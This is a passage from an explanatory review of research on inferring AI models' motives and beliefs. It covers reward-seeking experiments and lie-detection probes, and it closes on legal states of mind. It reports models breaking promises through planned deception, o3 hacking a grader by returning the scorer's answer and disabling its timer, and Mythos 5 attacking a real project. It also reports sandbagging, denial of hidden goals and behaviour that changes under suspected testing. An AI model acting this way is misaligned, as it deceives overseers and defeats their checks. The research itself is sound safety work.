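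The average gap in the grader's favour rose over the training run against all three of the other parties. The gap changed comparatively little when two of those parties conflicted with each other. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority, those gaps should have grown too. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

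Using the wrong kind of quotation mark harms nobody, so another experiment tested a conflict over honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. Some documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others implied the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. Each rate is based on about 300 samples.

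| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

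In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code and fail an unfinished task. It made the promise and planned to break it, calling this "explicit deception" in its reasoning. This is much better evidence of misalignment than a broken promise alone, because the model recalled what its developers wanted and recognised that it was deceiving the supervisor.

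### Belief or salience

In the honesty results, the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often before it read any documents than it did afterwards under either belief. The rates of 40% and 24% therefore understate how often the original checkpoint breaks promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading about honesty and promises made both copies more honest, whatever they believed about the grader.

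This doesn't explain the gap between copies, because both copies read about honesty. In the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing left the rate of broken promises almost unchanged, while the opposite belief cut it to 9%. The late checkpoint may have already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks, so only the opposite claim would have changed its beliefs.

A more serious problem arises if a model remembers one party's preference better than the other's. In another transcript, the late checkpoint used single quotation marks. It remembered that the grader liked them but didn't mention that the leadership preferred double ones. A model that has forgotten the leadership's preference isn't choosing between the two, and it may even assume that the leadership agrees with the grader. That assumption would be another case of belief transfer, which the opposing documents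 were meant to rule out.

Højmark and colleagues gave each party the same number of documents and almost exactly the same amount of text. They also considered whether later checkpoints might score higher because they had absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. They concluded that none of the alternatives they examined could adequately explain the rise. Greater reward-seeking is therefore the most likely explanation of the trend, but some doubt remains about any single gap.

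It is also debatable whether the training produces beliefs at all. Stewart Slocum and colleagues, whose work Højmark and colleagues cite, found that facts implanted this way affect loosely related tasks, survive hostile questioning and have internal representations similar to those of real facts. This roughly meets Dennett's standard for belief, since attributing the belief to the model predicts its behaviour well beyond the sentences used to teach it. But in early experiments, models often stated the implanted fact correctly when asked, then failed to use it in their work. Højmark and colleagues responded by dropping two parts of the standard training method that stop a model from bringing up implanted facts too often. This deliberately made the facts more salient, but models still rarely recalled them in some tasks.

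A gap of zero is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may not care about the grader or may not have recalled the belief during the task. An observer can't conclude that the model doesn't care about the grader without separate evidence that it recalled both preferences while working.

The extra training may also alter the preference under study. Before training on the documents, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known targets sided with their target in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards they did so in only 37% to 46%, though still about three times as often as they sided with either of the other parties. The training therefore weakened the preference in these models, which would tend to make the gaps too small. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and retrained models across a wide range of unrelated tasks, so they may have missed other effects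 of the training.

Larger samples would not remove these doubts. With 300 samples, the 87% figure is accurate to within about 4 points for that copy of the model, but the researchers normally trained only one copy for each condition. When they trained a smaller model five times, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation could be larger, because any two of the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

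### An end or a means

A model might follow its grader because it wants approval for its own sake, or because it wants something else and expects approval to keep training from changing it or to give it influence later. The measured gap can't distinguish these motives, because in both cases the model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and their definition of reward-seeking covers both motives.

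The two motives would lead to different behaviour if the grader's scores no longer affected anything. A model that wants approval as an end would still try to please the grader, while one that uses approval to protect another goal would have no reason to. An experiment could test this by training the model to believe that scores no longer influence its future. The model would then believe its other goal was safe whatever score it got, much as Ward and colleagues guarantee the outcome in their test for intention. The model would have to apply that belief while it worked, which is harder to ensure than with a belief about quotation marks.

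Some evidence suggests that models can reason as the second motive requires. An October 2026 report listed in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* found that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

A model could also follow the grader out of a kind of loyalty to its developers. They choose the grader, so the model might take its scores as better evidence of what they really want than anything their leaders say. The gap alone would look the same under this explanation, but the promise-breaking transcript doesn't fit it well, because the model reasoned about what would pass and not about what its developers wanted.

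Whatever the motive, developers may find it hard to train away. If they penalise a model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader checks for broken promises. It would then keep its promises in similar tests, and its developers couldn't tell from the results whether it had become more honest.

### Why the trait might spread

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes mostly from one training run of one model, and from short, fairly simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

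In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), an author writing as vigji tried to repeat the finding by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced the trait, or the documents may not have worked as well on Olmo, an ambiguity that Højmark and colleagues warn about.

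Training runs could well differ in this respect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can compare and test explanations that have mostly been qualitative.

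One possible pressure is the variety of the training tasks. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that helps with only one kind earns extra reward on 1% of attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it on nearly all attempts. In the toy model, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

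## Asking the system what it believes

A model asked what it believes may say what its evaluators would accept, because it learned to answer questions in training that rewarded approved answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether better feedback can prevent this. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

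### A weather reporter

The main example is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about rainfall but not one about sunshine. The system may still have a good idea of whether it was sunny, because sunshine affects the measurements.

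An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to spot offside players. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. The same is true if the referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules a correct report.

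Developers can reward correct answers when they know the truth, but they can't directly reward honest ones because they don't see the system's beliefs. Rewarding correct answers still often encourages honesty. If a referee earns a reward for every call that a perfect video review later confirms, the referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question.

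### Why correct feedback is not enough

In practice, the reward depends on how an evaluator judges the answer. Suppose the developers check answers about wind against an anemometer that works throughout training. A system that reports its best guess and a system that predicts what the developers will accept then give the same answers and get the same reward.

Later the anemometer jams and shows no wind on a windy day. The system knows about the fault but the developers don't. An honest system works out from the other measurements that it is probably windy, and says so. A system that predicts the developers' verdict says there is no wind. Friedl and colleagues call this second kind an evaluation simulator.

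The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer. One gives a point for the answer most likely to be true, and the other for the answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers get full marks on both scores. An evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator believes, therefore performs perfectly in training, and a training process that could produce any perfect performer could produce this one. The best answers under the two scores differ only in a new setting where the evaluator is wrong. The CoinRun agent's training was similarly ambiguous, since running right and getting the coin earned the same reward until somebody moved the coin.

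Predictable mistakes in marking the training answers make things worse. Suppose the developers do mark answers about sunshine, but always assume that cold days are cloudy. On a cold, dry day, a system that thinks sun is 70% likely gets no credit for saying so. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator.

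Random mistakes are less harmful. If the developers reach the wrong verdict one time in ten by chance, "sunny" has a 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 chance of matching their verdict and "cloudy" has a 0.34 chance, so the honest answer is still the best one.

The main theorem, about evaluators that make no mistakes in training, relies on several assumptions:

- The system and its developers describe the world using the same variables, so every question refers to something the system has a concept of.
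- The system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.
- The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess, which is wrong in at least one setting outside training.
- For all the developers know, training could produce any system that performs perfectly on the training data.

The theorem depends most on its last assumption. It might not apply if developers had good reason to think that training favours honest systems, perhaps because reporting a belief is simpler than modelling an evaluator. The theorem shows that good marks can't rule out an evaluation simulator, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce one.

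Rewarding accurate answers, as economists do when they use bets to measure beliefs, wouldn't solve the problem either. The rewards give an agent a reason to be honest each time it answers, but people want to ask a deployed model a question without having to check and reward the answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on a system's internal activity, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it covers only feedback on behaviour.

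### METR's question to o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on tests run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

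METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. The answer was stable, but o3 always gave it after making the plan. The answers therefore show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had considered the user's wishes while writing the program. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when investigators asked about its attack on a real project, yet it continued the attack when they let it keep working.

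Evidence from the time of the act is more useful. In a comment in its program, o3 wrote that the code would return the scorer's answer if it could find it, and that the grader's timing calls would have no effect. So o3 understood the exploit when it wrote the code. On a different task, METR tried separate instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, and not to "reward hack", the usual term for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. These made almost no difference. o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs with each instruction, although it had been told what the user wanted before it made its plan.

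Even this doesn't completely settle what o3 believed. METR suggests that a model might see such tasks as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. However, METR thought the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted, so it didn't condemn its work every time METR asked. These answers could be sincere mistakes or attempts to excuse the cheating. Asking the same question about honest solutions would be a useful control, showing how often o3 wrongly disowns them. Similarly, if the coding agent deleted the script and then admitted that reviewers relied on it, an investigator would need to check whether it had known this beforehand or worked it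 out from the question.

### What chains of thought leave out

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so the chain of thought doesn't depend on hindsight. To measure how faithful it is, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced their answers.

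How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured for one kind of influence applies to another.

Chains of thought can still be useful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a post in which METR argues that they may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful" in this sense. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but a complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing down the steps. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reported that the most sophisticated known examples of deception by language models all relied on written reasoning.

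METR's work with OpenAI supports this. OpenAI ran METR's automatic cheating detector on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 others chosen at random. In every chain of thought that METR examined, the reasoning was very similar to o3's visible output. However, the detector had picked most of these cases based on their text, so they are a poor guide to how often o3 cheated without writing about it.

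Chains of thought may also become less useful as models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes that read the activity before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes that read the activity after the reasoning did better. The internal activity therefore carried information about the cause of the answer, whether or not the model mentioned that cause.

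Researchers would also like to use probes to detect deception, but they have to check first that the probes work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this is the main obstacle. A fair test needs examples that researchers have already labelled as deceptive or honest. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the label depends on what the model believed and wanted. To decide this, researchers have to interpret the model's behaviour, which is the difficulty that the detector was supposed to avoid. Three kinds of case cause trouble:

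- **Learned habits:** a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to see whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice raises the same question.
- **Role-play:** in one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and has a security breach to hide from the President. It assured him that everything was secure, but wrote the reply like a scene in a novel, with descriptions of its own posture. When the researchers asked who was likely to write prompts from that collection of tests, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
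- **Changed beliefs:** when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to make it say otherwise. A prompt that told it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

Using the chain of thought to label examples only partly solves the problem, because it identifies just the lies that a model writes about there. A detector could pass the test by recognising signs of that writing and still miss every other lie.

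### Models with hidden beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to create more trustworthy examples. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hold a hidden belief or follow a hidden habit, and to deny it when asked. One version believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When a user asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, then denied it.

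The researchers also gave the models tasks unlike those in training. The user's gender mattered in these new tasks, but nobody mentioned it. The versions with beliefs about gender acted on them in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. This suggests these versions had learned more than a set phrase, though they didn't always apply the belief when it was relevant.

Cooney and colleagues then compared lie detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first, a prompt led an ordinary model to lie. In the second, the trained models denied their hidden beliefs or habits. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

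| Detector | Lies caused by a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A second language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that such testing is circular, since proving that a model holds a belief it denies is a form of lie detection, and a test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though the detectors might help as one tool among several.

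### The same denial from two models

The strongest reply so far comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. Their probes look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, without trying to label the intentions behind them. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood. For example, the model might tell the user a different result from the one a tool reported.

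They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text. In one test, two models both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

This result also helps with a problem like the one Friedl and colleagues identified. A probe trained on labelled falsehoods might learn to recognise statements an evaluator would call false, instead of statements the model believes are false. A probe that had learned to match the evaluator's judgements could not have told the two denials apart, because an evaluator who saw only the text would treat them alike.

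Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a median AUC of 90.8% across eight models with hidden goals. The AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Cooney and colleagues' two probes had a median of 75% on their trained models, seven of which Hollinsworth and colleagues reused. The improvement is large, though the two sets of models were not identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data, and their probe combined information from many layers of the network.

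Their approach removes the need to infer what a model wants, but they still have to decide what it believes. They accept that a model believes something if its input gives clear evidence for it, if the model says so when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if it could not have done well in training without learning it. The second and third criteria rely on behaviour and can fail, but they fail for different reasons. So a probe trained mostly on the first kind of case that also succeeds on the others has probably found something the three have in common.

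A detector is hard to check when the model's belief is in doubt. One of the eight models had learned to do badly on purpose at maths questions in English, and to deny this. The probe's AUC for this model was only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right, because the model did not necessarily believe that it had this habit when asked. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUC rose to 93%.

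Cooney and colleagues had found that their models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Both findings could be correct if the model represents the habit while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself. But researchers who explain a detector's failures by doubting that the model holds the relevant belief need separate evidence for that doubt, because otherwise no result could count against the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues provided some such evidence, including results from a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

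Asking the model directly worked about as well as the probe, as long as the researchers could see its output probabilities. They followed each denial with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. This had a median AUC of 91.3%. A model can therefore keep denying something while giving an admission a higher probability when the denial is false than when it is true. Someone who sees only the written answer would miss this difference.

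Developers could use a probe to give feedback in training, as Friedl and colleagues suggest, but this might make the probe less reliable. METR warns that penalising cheating whenever a monitor catches it can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained to evade them.

The setting of the question also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, an investigator who questioned the model through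 a free account could get an honest denial from a system that would mislead business customers.

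## Whether a model's inferred values predict its later choices

A model's choices may reveal a goal that it denies having. Researchers can estimate a model's values from one set of choices and check whether the estimate predicts another set. The second set may come from more questions of the same kind or from quite different behaviour, such as how hard the model works on a task.

### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

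Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which outcome in each pair they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often each outcome was chosen.

They then estimated a utility for each outcome. Their method assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ, in the bell shape of a normal distribution. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

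Pr(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose σ² is 0.5 for every outcome, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a model picks a parrot over a goldfish 84% of the time, the parrot's average utility is 1 point higher, because Φ(1) = 0.84. If it picks the goldfish over a stick insect equally often, it should pick the parrot over the stick insect 98% of the time, because Φ(2) = 0.98. Researchers can test predictions like this on pairs that they left out of the fit.

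The larger models' choices were very consistent. A model that prefers the parrot to the goldfish, the goldfish to the stick insect and the stick insect to the parrot has a cycle in its preferences, and no utility scale can represent it exactly. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Expected utility theory also requires the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars, to equal the average utility of its possible results, and the larger models came closer to meeting this requirement.

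Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of people or animals saved. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

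So random error can't explain these choices, but their consistency could have several sources. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suspect that the models learned them from overlapping training text. A model could reproduce a consistent ranking of outcomes from that text without pursuing any of those outcomes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a utility curve for each country, U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for two countries, a ten-to-one rate corresponds to a gap of only 2.3a between their curves, and an error of 0.7a in that gap would double or halve the rate. The ranking of the countries is therefore more reliable than the ten-to-one figure.

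### Answers that depend on the format

Suppose a model always answers "A". If researchers ask about each pair of outcomes in both orders, each outcome wins half the time, and the model appears indifferent in the fit. This keeps the position bias out of the utilities, but the model will still answer "A" when someone later asks it a single question in one order.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) measures such biases directly. In one test, a model chooses among four meaningless labels that appear in changing orders, and the researchers count the same roughly 50 choices by label and by position. No option is better than another, so consistently choosing one label or position shows a bias towards it. Other tests check whether a model judges an answer differently depending on who supposedly wrote it. The full dataset covers 132,750 requests to 59 model versions.

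In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to show which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results stay the same when the presentation changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's view. Changes in wording and format shifted the models' apparent preferences. They concluded that such surveys need systematic checks before anyone relies on them.

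This doesn't contradict the orderly utilities, because a model could have one consistent ranking when asked what it prefers and a different one when asked what is better for the world. Testing on left-out pairs in the first format would never reveal the second ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently across variations of the same comparison, so the problem may shrink as models improve. However, a high score on left-out pairs isn't evidence that it has shrunk.

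Some effects of context are regular enough to predict. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose whether to buy a premium product after cues that suggested either pleasure or practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option after a pleasure cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248%, while paying with a gift card rather than from a checking account raised it by only 36%. People's choices shift in the same direction. An observer who fitted utilities to choices made after one kind of cue would make bad predictions about choices made after the other, but could correct them by making the utilities depend on the cue.

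### From choosing to acting

A wrong rule can still predict one kind of data accurately. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's laws and seemed to rely on shortcuts that worked only for the task at hand. Fitted utilities could fail in the same way, by capturing how a model answers questions about its preferences rather than the preferences it acts on.

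A model can also state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026). The models still had stable preferences, such as explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. According to *Social Priors* (2026), which borrows the method, the largest preference known from this research concerns tedious work. These results show that preferences can guide which task a model takes on, but not whether a model would work harder to get what it prefers.

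Zhou and Ackerman tested that with prizes. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt presented the work as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize. The researchers ran 8,400 such comparisons, and further ones with other changes to the prompt:

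| First version | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize that the model ranks high | Prize that it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Model told that it is "world-class" | Model told that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance (50%). It didn't rise as the gap in utility grew, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The second row shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed.

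Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models. Alternatively, the models may have wanted the outcomes but not believed the sponsor was real, in which case a better prize gave them no reason to write better. The fourth row shows that the prize had some effect on their writing, but safety training might make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not it expects anyone to pay out. A fairer test would give an agent visible control over a real donation. Still, a developer who had used these utilities to predict effort would have done no better than chance.

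A model's inferred utilities seem to predict its later behaviour better when that behaviour is also a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Even when a model's values are inferred from its choices, they predict its other choices imperfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted only to survey-style questions to predict how models would play the final round of economic games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. They were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.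 What those errors meant for the partner and the environment depended on the game and the model.

### Stated values, dilemmas and risky behaviour

A model's stated values can be a worse guide than its choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several comparisons, including one by Gu and colleagues, who found that models' stated and revealed preferences differ substantially. It also cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

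Indirect measures can also mislead about what a model will choose. In a word-association task, GPT-4o strongly linked men with male-dominated jobs. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the same model did not systematically favour men when it selected candidates for those jobs.

Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, inferred models' values from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Each action is labelled with the values it favours, such as truthfulness, care or privacy, and any risky behaviour it involves, such as deception or seeking power. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same test, explains the scoring. Each dilemma counts as a match won by the values behind the chosen action, and the Elo system, also used to rank chess players, converts the results into ratings for the 16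 values. Across models, privacy generally ranks high and creativity low.

Chiu and colleagues found that these ratings predict risky choices in the dilemmas and risky behaviour in HarmBench, a separate set of tests. Even the ratings for a value as innocent as care helped predict risky behaviour.

The first result partly follows from the method, because the same actions carry both kinds of label. If the truthful action is usually the one without deception, a model with a high rating for truthfulness must have chosen few deceptive actions. HarmBench is a better test because its cases weren't used to produce the ratings. But each model has only one rating for each value, so the ratings can at best help a developer judge which of two models is riskier, not predict which requests will lead either of them to misbehave.

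### Models that suspect a test

All these studies observed models in tests, and a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it writes this down. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same way whatever it believes about being tested. If a model had perfect awareness and perfect invariance, tests would still predict its behaviour in use.

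In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. A model that considers this possibility also hasn't necessarily concluded that it is being evaluated.

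Suppose that a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 test runs, but writes in 96% of them that it suspects a test. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, the true rate of harmful action is probably below about 0.3%. If suspicion might affect its behaviour, only the other 40 runs show how the model acts when it does not suspect a test, and a clean record in 40 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Even that assumes the model had no unwritten suspicions in those 40 runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the chance that evaluation awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

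Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects what Mythos 5.2 does. cheema reports that Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of its behavioural tests. In 43% of them, a judge model found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The model might have acted more cautiously, or taken a risk because nothing seemed to be at stake.

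Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the test's 43 runs. If it attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, the test would make it look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

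The model's belief that the situation was simulated probably doesn't explain every attack, given how it answered direct questions about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when the two organisations investigated the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Either would produce the same test results, but only better training gives a reason to expect the improvement to last in use.

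Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. The comparison works only if removing the signs lowers the model's suspicion, which may be difficult with a model that is suspicious 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues train a belief into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, but their coding tasks could still look like tests. Replayed requests from real users would probably look more natural. If the model behaved the same way in both versions, researchers would still have to check its reasoning or internal activity to see whether it had been less suspicious in one of them.

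## Legal tests of knowledge and recklessness, and a trading program's mistake

Researchers who want to know why a model did something can run it again with one sentence changed, but a court usually has to decide what somebody knew or intended on a single past occasion, using whatever evidence is left. Criminal law defines these states of mind, using definitions that lawyers developed for people and sometimes apply to companies. In 2020, judges in Singapore faced a related question in a contract dispute over deals that two computer programs had made without anyone on either side knowing until afterwards.

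### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code* is a criminal code that the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, wrote for US states to adapt. Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose rules on mental states show its influence. The Code distinguishes four states of mind (mens rea), which Bob's garage fire can illustrate:

| State | What the Code requires when the offence involves a result | Example |
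|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Bob means to burn the garage |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it | Bob is sure that the fire will destroy Alice's car |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Bob realises that the fire may well spread to a neighbour's house |
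| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | It never occurs to Bob that somebody may be asleep in the garage |

Recklessness also requires that disregarding the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about. Negligence has a similar requirement, but it applies to failing to notice the risk.

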